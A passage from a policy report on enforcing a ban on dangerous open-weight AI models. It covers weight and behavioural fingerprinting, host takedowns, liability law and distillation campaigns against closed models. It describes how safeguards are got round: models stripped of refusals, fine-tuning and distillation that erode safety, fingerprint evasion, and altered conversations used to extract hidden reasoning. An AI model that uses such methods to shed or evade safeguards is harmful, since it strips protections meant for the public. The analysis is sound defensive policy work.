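An investigator who has both models' files can check a claim that one was derived from the other without trusting anyone's label. For the Portuguese hospital's model, subtracting the original grid *W* from the modified grid *W* + *BA* leaves *BA*. That difference has 4,096 columns, but each is a combination of the same 16 columns in *B*. Two models that different companies trained from scratch would almost never differ in such a simple way.

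Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the difference between the original and fine-tuned models has no such neat pattern. But the changes are usually small compared with the weights, and the two models remain much more alike than unrelated models are. Compression rounds the weights but doesn't hide the resemblance. If a model is a simple average of two known models, an investigator can often work out how much each contributed.

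A match between two models' weights is strong evidence that one was derived from the other. A basic comparison will miss the match if someone has reordered a model's internal units, which changes the file but not the model's answers, though more careful methods can correct for this. Heavy further training weakens the match. The method can't detect distillation, which transfers no weights.

Resemblance alone also doesn't show which model came first. The difference between *W* and *W* + *BA* is the same size whichever came first, and under a ban the order could decide which state is responsible. Laufer and colleagues cite one clue, that models higher in a family tree tend to have larger weights, but this doesn't prove the order of any particular pair. *Witness Overlap* (2026) studies this problem with 160 descendants from 16 families, the largest with about 8 billion weights. A state would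 still need to know whether a method that works on those models also works on models hundreds of times larger.

The source of a model can also be hard to define. One of the 16 families is built on one of the Alibaba models that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. Comparing weights would trace the family to Alibaba, but much of its reasoning ability came from DeepSeek. If a dangerous derivative appeared, either company could plausibly say that the other had supplied the important part.

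### Fingerprints in files and in behaviour

Evaluators can identify an original release by its cryptographic fingerprint, which is extremely reliable for exact copies. A hub could use fingerprints to recognise a file re-uploaded under another name. But they can't link a compressed copy to its original, and compressing the same model with different settings produces files with different fingerprints.

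Investigators can check a model's behavioural fingerprint without access to its weights. A developer might train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to suspected derivatives. Investigators can also compare two models' answers to a large set of ordinary questions. These methods could identify the model behind a paid online service, where investigators cannot compare files.

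They are less reliable, especially against someone who wants to hide a model's origin. Further training may erase the odd answer, and a rival could train an unrelated model to give it. A distilled model may resemble its teacher in ordinary answers without sharing any weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with signals in AI-generated content, which people can remove or forge with fairly simple methods. Casper and colleagues list model tracing among the field's open technical problems.

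### Whether a state could keep a register

A state could probably build a useful register of public derivatives if the hubs cooperated. Uploaders would name the model theirs was derived from, and software would check the claim by comparing a sample of the new model's weights with those of known original releases. Checking 2,200 new models a day against 1,000 originals would take 2.2 million comparisons a day, whereas comparing all 3.19 million models with one another would take about five trillion. Most pairs would need no detailed comparison, because the models differ in size or structure.

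The register could focus on the models people use. If 1.5 percent of repositories receive 99.2 percent of downloads, inspectors could cover nearly all downloads by examining about 44,000 models. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $460. At that price, testing all 44,000 models would cost around $20 million, and less in practice because most are small. The choice of popularity measure would matter, because Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between downloads and likes (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

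Assigning each entry to a country would be harder. Hugging Face reports that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or from groups without a clear geographic base. The hub's location is known, so the state that hosts it could act on the files. But often no one could tell from the register which state should be held responsible for the person who made them, and requiring identity documents would discourage some honest contributors.

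A register would miss private copies, so officials could use it to make claims only about a named set of public repositories on a particular date. It would be of more practical use if evaluators discovered a danger in an original release. In the IBM family, for example, officials could find the 146 known derivatives, check which ones shared the danger and warn the people running them.

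## What happens when hosting platforms remove models

Officials could use a register to identify which public derivatives share a danger. The host, the company that stores the files or runs them for others, would usually have to remove those derivatives. A host has an address, knows which account uploaded a file and can delete it in seconds, so a state that can't search private computers might do most of its enforcement through hosts. Hosts have removed several well-known models since 2022. In nearly every case copies stayed available or soon came back, and nobody seems to have measured whether the removals reduced the number of people using the models.

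### Which hosts a state could reach

| Host | Where it is based | What it does | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States and France | Stores weights and runs some models for visitors | Delete files, close accounts, obtain records |
| GitHub | United States | Stores code, including tools that modify models | Delete tools and instructions |
| Ollama | United States | Lists models that its program installs on a personal computer | Delist a model, though installed copies keep working |
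| ModelScope | China | Stores weights | The same as for Hugging Face, if China gives the order |
| Cloud companies | Mostly United States and China | Run open models or rent out computers | Stop offering a model, close a customer's account |
| File-sharing networks | No central operator | Pass pieces of a file between users' computers | Pursue individual users or the sites that index files |

Hugging Face (2024) describes itself as based in both the United States and France, so either government could probably give it orders. The American chip company Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that the platform has more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies, and promises it will keep supporting open-weight models from every developer. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*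 describes some users who still wanted a fallback and promoted file-sharing networks as a way to distribute models without censorship by a corporate owner.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some open models ready to use, and because they load the weights themselves, they know which model is running. They also rent out bare machines, on which customers install what they like, and they don't normally inspect the files. A state still has some leverage over the largest models. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes need at least three servers with eight H100 chips each, so most people who want to run a stripped version would have to rent. This leverage doesn't extend to small models that run on a laptop.

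### What the hosts' rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy matches the cyber part of a weapons-assistance ban most closely. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces a clause that forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A second clause, in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, forbids terrorist content and any sexual content involving minors. Neither clause names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model tuned to help with them might count as terrorist or unlawful content, but a moderator would have to argue that it does.

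Before uploading a model, users must also take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face added this requirement in 2025 under pressure from the online safety regulator in Australia, where the company isn't based. The regulator can seek fines of up to A$49.5 million.

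Removing a model's refusals doesn't in itself break the policy, because a model stripped of them isn't necessarily designed for attacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) found a month later that the same maker still offered another stripped GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other makers were also advertising models for offensive security. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the rest. If the name was the reason, the maker could have complied by changing it.

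Moderation on Hugging Face depends heavily on complaints. When a user reports a repository, the site opens a public discussion about it, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists four possible responses to models that users flag as high risk: showing the model less prominently, asking the author to restrict downloads, asking the author to make it private, and disabling access. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company promises to intervene in disputes "only when necessary". It also has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to a guide to the site by Australia's eSafety Commissioner. That scan protects downloaders' computers but doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

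GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had a similar problem with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code for attacking Microsoft's email software, and security researchers objected. GitHub then rewrote its rules to allow research tools that could also do harm, while forbidding direct support for attacks in progress. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) studies GitHub alongside Hugging Face because both have to govern tools as well as speech. Ollama's registry carries stripped models. Chinese law requires platforms such as ModelScope to verify users' identities, remove prohibited content and report it. No one appears to have studied whether ModelScope treats stripped models as prohibited.

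### Attempts to remove language models

Hugging Face's first well-known removal of a model came in June 2022, before the company had a content policy. A YouTuber had fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan, then let it post there over 30,000 times. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if its author added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked the model completely. Copies remain available on other sites.

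The leak of Meta's first LLaMA models tested removal on a larger scale. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices, including one that led GitHub to take down a program for fetching the files. By then people had been sharing the weights directly between their computers for more than two weeks, and a programmer had published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. Converted copies stayed on Hugging Face for months. Meta had a plausible copyright claim and the main hosts were in its own country, advantages that a state enforcing a ban might lack. The effect of the removals on use can't be isolated, because Meta released Llama 2 in July for almost anyone to download.

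The most relevant recent case is an account that repackaged stripped models to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs counted 936 such files from it, 11 percent of all the compressed copies in its census. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had gathered their data. The study doesn't give a reason or make clear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them.

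10a Labs states that copies persist elsewhere. This is very likely, because the account repackaged models that other people had published, and its loss didn't affect those originals. But 10a Labs didn't count the surviving copies or check whether anyone replaced the missing ones. Its claim that removing an original hardly affects supply is also in tension with its claim that redistribution is concentrated enough for action against a few accounts to matter. A follow-up study could test the second claim by searching for each of the 936 files and tracking downloads of their nearest substitutes.

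### Image models and child abuse material

Image generators used to make child sexual abuse material are the closest precedent for treating a model file as contraband, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries and hosts already share systems for detecting them. Removal faces the same obstacle here as with weapons, which is that people can run open models offline. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that offenders prefer open models for this reason, since there is little opportunity for moderation offline.

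In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a public dataset used to train the Stable Diffusion image models contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. They recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless the models had safety measures. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, when Runway, which had published it there, deleted the page without a public explanation. Within days, users uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, and it also became popular.

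Civitai, a hub for image models, carried out a much larger removal. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models that imitate real people, many of which users had used to make sexual images without consent, and deleted at least 50,000. By July, more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of those deleted, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The number may have been higher, since volunteers were still uploading.

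These volunteers gave the files bland names so that nobody browsing Hugging Face could tell what they were. A separate website let people find the new copy of a deleted model by searching for its old name, old address or cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprints still worked because the volunteers had not changed the files. Hugging Face could have run the same search and deleted every match. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the prolific uploaders Transformer reviewed still had their accounts. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and it encouraged people to report such content.

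Because of the disguise, casual visitors could no longer find the models by searching for a celebrity's name. This probably reduced use somewhat, but neither Civitai nor the reporters measured the effect.

Hugging Face also runs tools on its own computers, which gives it more control than it has over downloaded files. In a July 2026 letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites tests by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Of nearly 500 image-editing tools, 3 percent showed signs of checking their output and none checked requests. AI Forensics also set up its own tools without advertising them as sexual, but 73 percent of the requests they received were sexual. Nearly 7 percent of those, or about one in twenty of all requests, involved a minor. Hugging Face has reportedly said that it can't technically filter requests or scan outputs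 across the whole platform, and Hassan asked it to explain why. Moderators who miss images that almost anyone would recognise as abusive are unlikely to do better with biology, where judging an answer takes an expert.

Governments have begun to legislate against the tools themselves. In February 2025 the UK introduced a bill to make it a crime to create, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse images. The definition includes electronic information, so it can cover model weights. But it depends on purpose, so a general model that is merely able to produce such images would probably fall outside it. A weapons law written the same way would cover a model advertised for attacks but might miss an equally capable one with a neutral description. The UK later proposed exempting authorised organisations that test models for this ability, and a weapons law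 would need a similar exemption.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relays the criticism that a ban on apps misses tools that people can use directly on the hub. It is too early to know how regulators will treat the hub.

### Whether removal changes who uses a model

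Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the main case for acting through hosts in an August 2026 article for Tech Policy Press. He argues that people who want a banned model must either download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, and that US law can reach both. A ban would push the model underground, he says, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as other goods on the dark web. He adds that governments still ban guns and child abuse material even though some criminals get them.

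One objection is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban stops only people who obey it. The Centre for Future Generations agrees in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that copies spread quickly after release. At one gigabit a second, gpt-oss-120b, a medium-sized model of 60 gigabytes, takes about eight minutes to download, and the larger Kimi K3 takes about three hours. Either way, people can make many copies before a government finishes drafting an order.

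The removals support the objection as far as availability goes, since a determined person could still get LLaMA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and thousands of the Civitai models afterwards. MacCarthy is also wrong that everyone needs a platform or a cloud, because a file-sharing network and a privately owned server are enough. Criminals have shown they will make the effort. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites an analysis of 212 malicious services, some of which were built on stripped models.

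But MacCarthy's argument is mainly about ordinary use, where convenience seems to matter a great deal. In the 10a Labs data, 43 percent of the applications built on stripped models mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers evidently prefer models they can install with one command. If Ollama and Hugging Face both dropped a model, many of these developers would probably choose another.

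Better measurements exist for film piracy than for any model removal. Danaher, Smith and Telang studied what happened when Britain ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. Blocking one large site in 2012 had little effect, because users went to others. Blocking 53 sites in November 2014 reduced total piracy by about a fifth. The comparison isn't exact, because viewers keep looking for new films, while someone planning an attack needs to obtain a model only once. Still, the results suggest that a state gains little by acting against a single host and might gain something by acting against most hosts together.

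The value of that gain depends on the harm. Many people of modest skill attempt cyberattacks, so making stripped models less convenient to get could prevent some attacks. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, distinguished criminals who strip a model themselves from a site that offers one to everybody. Very few people try to build a biological weapon, and those who do are likely to be persistent. A removal might stop someone acting on impulse, but a state couldn't assure its treaty partners that it had kept the model from a serious group.

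MacCarthy accepts that hosts and users outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scam centres. This cooperation would be essential for open-weight models, because neither country can order the removal of a file from the other's platforms, such as ModelScope in China and Hugging Face in the United States.

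### Duties that states could place on hosts

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) includes distributors, along with developers and governments, among those whose mistakes could contribute to an attack. States could require hosts to take several measures, most of which resemble existing practices.

Hosts could screen uploads, but testing every model would be very expensive. Ten attempts on UK AISI's simulated network cost $460, so testing the 2,200 models that arrive on Hugging Face each day would cost about $1 million a day. Far fewer uploads are stripped models. 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 a month at the peak in early 2026, including compressed copies, or roughly 30 to 35 a day. A small team could look at each one and test those made from capable releases. This would miss stripped models whose makers don't describe them as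 stripped, unless the host also compared weights.

Hosting platforms could restrict downloads. Hugging Face already lets authors "gate" a model, so that users must share a username and email address to get the files (Hugging Face, *Gated models*). But the author controls the gate, so the maker of a stripped model would decide who could have it. One of the stripped GLM-5.3 models that Stokel-Walker found was already gated. A useful rule would put the host or an independent body in charge of access and require more than an email address.

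Hosts could share lists of fingerprints for files that any of them has removed, as social media companies do for terrorist videos and abuse images. This would have caught the Civitai re-uploads, but it would fail against anyone who changed a single weight. For images, companies use fingerprints that survive small changes. Hosts could approximate this for models by comparing weights, though this would take more effort and produce more errors. Hosts would also need to protect the lists, because the Civitai volunteers used fingerprints to help people find deleted models.

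A notice-and-removal duty would require a host to remove a model within a fixed time after an official report. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. People download gpt-oss-120b about 3 million times a month, or about 200,000 times in 48 hours. Most derivatives get far fewer downloads, so a fast notice could sometimes arrive before a dangerous file has spread. A state would gain more by having hosts hold back derivatives of the most capable releases until someone has checked them.

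Hosts could also report dangerous uploads to a government. American platforms must already report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, although federal law doesn't require them to search for it. A similar duty for models would need a definition of a dangerous model that moderators could apply without doing biology experiments.

These duties would also burden honest researchers. The experiments on refusals and tamper resistance needed stripped models, and defenders sometimes need models that don't refuse. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff needed one after an attack in July 2026. A university researcher could apply for access and wait, but an independent researcher in a country without a recognised licensing body might lose access altogether. Criminals would get the models from file-sharing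 networks instead.

### What hosts are liable for now

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content from its users unless it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. It must let people report such content, and give the uploader reasons if it removes something. If it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must inform the authorities. EU law bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users upload. The main gap for a weapons ban is that no EU law makes a model stripped of its safeguards illegal as such, so a notice that merely identified one would not oblige the host to delete it.

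The Act's strictest duties, which include assessing risks to society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it appears to be below that threshold, though the legal count can include visitors without accounts.

American hosts have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of what users upload. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal law or copyright claims, which is why Meta could send copyright notices over LLaMA. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends them for a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A host that stores three million models will rarely know what a recipient intends. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers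 answers from a model that the host itself runs.

Gorwa and Veale concluded that model hubs were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" because neither platform law nor AI law had been written with them in mind. Australia's rules and the UK bill have closed a small part of that gap for child abuse material. The gap mostly remains for weapons assistance, and a state that joined a ban would have to outlaw some class of model files before its hosts had a clear duty to remove them.

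### What a host's records would prove to another state

Suppose the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove a dangerous derivative and wanted to show China that the file had been taken down. Hugging Face could supply the file's fingerprint, the dates it appeared and disappeared, the account that uploaded it and the number of downloads. China could confirm the removal by visiting the page. Some of this information is already public. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides weekly download histories for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, and researchers could use data like these to find out whether earlier removals led users to download other copies on the same hub.

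Download counts are weak evidence of how far a file has spread. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed software to steal data. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports that the attackers may have inflated that number to make the repository look popular. Counts can also understate the spread, because one person can download a file once and pass it to a thousand others.

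A list of people who were granted access to a gated model is more informative, but a username and an email address don't establish who someone is or which country they are in. The hub's records also don't show how a model is used, although The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that a cloud company hosting an open model may keep some records of use. A cloud company could confirm that it had stopped offering a model, but it couldn't easily tell what its customers were running on rented machines.

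China might also suspect that the host had edited its records. Hugging Face could reduce that suspicion by publishing a signed, time-stamped log of removals as they happened, so that others could detect any later change. Such a log would support only the claim that on given dates the United States ordered named hosts to remove particular files and the hosts complied. It would not show how many people in the country had kept a copy, which the territory claim would require.

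## Evidence on distillation from closed models into open weights

Hosts can remove a dangerous derivative only if someone finds it. Comparing weights is the most reliable way to trace a derivative, but it doesn't reveal distillation. A closed model could therefore meet every condition of a weapons-assistance ban while an open-weight model with no effective safeguards learns much of its ability from the closed model's answers. American companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers have collected answers from US models on a very large scale, but they have published far more about the collection than about what the resulting models learned.

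### How one model learns from another

In distillation, one model, called the student, is trained on the answers of another, called the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores the replies. The distiller then discards the bad ones, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For an answer made of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training reduces the sum of −log *q*(*yᵢ*), where *q*(*yᵢ*) is the probability the student assigns to token *yᵢ* given the question and the preceding tokens. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, its contribution to the sum falls from 1.6 to 0.2.

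A final answer contains little information about how to reach it. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a student trained on that reasoning can learn the intermediate steps too, which is why closed developers often hide or summarise it. A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and training rewards high scores, so the student may never train on any text the teacher wrote.

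Training on the answers is cheap. Suppose a distiller collects 16 million answers of about 1,000 tokens each. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a model of 70 billion weights on them takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 7 × 10²¹ operations. A rented server with eight high-end chips could finish in under four weeks for about $9,000. A run of this size would go unmonitored under even the strictest draft treaty described earlier. Buying the answers would cost much more, about $400,000 at an assumed $25 per million tokens.

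### What American companies and agencies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies. During its campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

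OpenAI had complained to a House committee eleven days earlier that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and was hiding the origin of its requests, according to TechInformed. Google reported a much smaller attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) named seven Chinese companies. The table gives its own counts.

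| Company | February report | September report | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, tool use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading |
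| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, later hacking |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Replies to its own users' coding sessions |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Transcripts bought from vendors |

The Z.AI entry matters most for a weapons-assistance ban. Anthropic says that before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, its researchers built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. This is compatible with Z.AI's account, since training on another model's solutions is a form of post-training.

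The US government made the same general accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and promised that the government would work with American companies to identify them (AP, 2026). He also wrote that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models (quoted by ASIS International).

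In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the American models each of the six firms targeted. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them.

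### Denials, and what outsiders can confirm

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, as the United States threatened sanctions, China called on it to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

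DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI models. This complicates any accusation based on resemblance, because a model can pick up another model's phrases, and even its name, without its developer querying that model.

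No independent body has published an examination of Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all seven companies. The three agencies have sources that companies lack, but the government and companies also share information, so their claims may rest partly on the same evidence. It is fairly safe to conclude that large networks of false accounts collected Claude's answers. The links to particular companies are plausible but unproven, and the claim that the answers improved particular models is even harder to check from outside.

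The size of the campaigns is also a poor guide to how much training data they produced. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these replies, but the rest may never have been used to train a student model. Z.AI used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected.

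Anthropic told two senators in a letter dated 10 June that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext. To reach 151 million for May to July, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day after 5 June, more than three times its earlier rate. Either Anthropic's discovery did little to slow the campaign, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

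### Which abilities pass to the student

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek's work with its own model, R1. DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher model. For a developer with a limited budget, copying a strong model's reasoning can work better than trying to develop it from scratch.

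Anthropic has measured how much access to a model's full reasoning helps distillation. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by about 9 points but still left the student capable at programming.

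Earlier work found much narrower gains. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. People rated these models' replies highly, but the models had mainly copied ChatGPT's style, and they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the data barely covered.

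That result seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. The explanation is reasonable, since the student models of 2023 were small and learned mostly from short answers without detailed reasoning. However, Anthropic has published no data for the claim, and a treaty partner would want some.

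### Whether refusals and filters pass too

A student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals. Distillers who want a model that programs well have no use for refusals, so they will usually discard them while cleaning the data. The teacher's other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, are separate from its answers, so distillation can't transfer them.

Distillation can also make a student model refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had collected from an OpenAI model. The Llama model then complied with about 16 percent of harmful requests, up from under 1 percent. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* that a model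 distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was less safe than it had been before distillation.

A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because its developer can deliberately collect refusals from the teacher or add them afterwards. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "do not transfer" is right as a default, but the safety of the published model depends on whether the developer takes such steps.

Filters on a closed model give only partial protection. They can block answers to dangerous questions, but in the chemistry experiment mentioned earlier, training an open model on a closed model's harmless-looking answers narrowed its gap with an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous tasks by about 40 percent. If the open model scored 20 on those tasks and the frontier model scored 70, training would raise the open model's score to about 40 without using any answer that a filter should have blocked.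 Whether that breaches a ban depends on where the states set the threshold *T*.

There is some evidence that strict filters help against direct collection. According to Anthropic, Z.AI first tried to collect hacking answers from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards, and switched to models it considered easier.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy argument into one news cycle. Commentators also began using distillation to explain test scores. They suggested that K3 had learned programming from Claude but had done badly at building attacks because Claude refused to demonstrate them.

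Anthropic's description of the abilities Moonshot targeted is consistent with this, since it lists coding, tool use and data analysis but not hacking. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also supports it, describing the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", with very large gains in some abilities, especially where a laboratory lacks its own training for them.

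At least three other explanations fit. Moonshot may have given K3 little training in security. This explanation has the most direct support, because Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's later gains partly to security tasks. However, the company hasn't shown where all the training data came from.

Small differences in general skill could also produce large differences on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 36 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 85 percent of the time does so about 4 percent of the time. K3 could therefore be slightly worse at everything and still do very badly on complete attacks. The evaluators may also have missed some of its ability in their short preliminary assessment.

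Anthropic cites distillation as part of the reason GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking, while commentators cited it as the reason K3 is weak. Both explanations could be right if Z.AI collected solutions to hacking puzzles and Moonshot didn't. Testing this would require training the same base model with and without the collected answers, and only the developers have the material to do that.

### Defences, sanctions and bills as of December 2026

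Closed developers can make collection harder by checking who their customers are. Anthropic now requires proof of identity from some suspicious accounts and bans those that don't provide it. But resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic therefore also looks for coordinated accounts that send thousands of near-identical requests about one narrow ability.

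Anthropic has also made Claude's reasoning harder to obtain. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that customers receive the reasoning encrypted, and that distillers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The service now detects such changes. This check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for several other models.

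In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that these and other methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, the figure refers to reasoning, and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Ordinary answers are still useful to a distiller, as shown by the student model that scored 71.8 percent. The detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but that could still mean thousands of mistakes in 10 million honest requests. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, and that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defenses.

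Kratsios predicted that better detection would undermine laboratories that rely on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It is too early to tell whether he was right. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic's October post, but Moonshot may have collected the data for it months earlier.

Legal measures have moved more slowly. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*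 (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

The Commerce Department can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the April memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and a link to chip controls.

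### The objection that everyone distils

Distillation is an ordinary and useful technique, as its critics agree. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the September advisory calls it "legitimate and useful". Anthropic notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign, with developers using a model to clean up and refine data they already have. The Portuguese hospital might use distillation by asking a large model to draft sample letters and training a small one on them.

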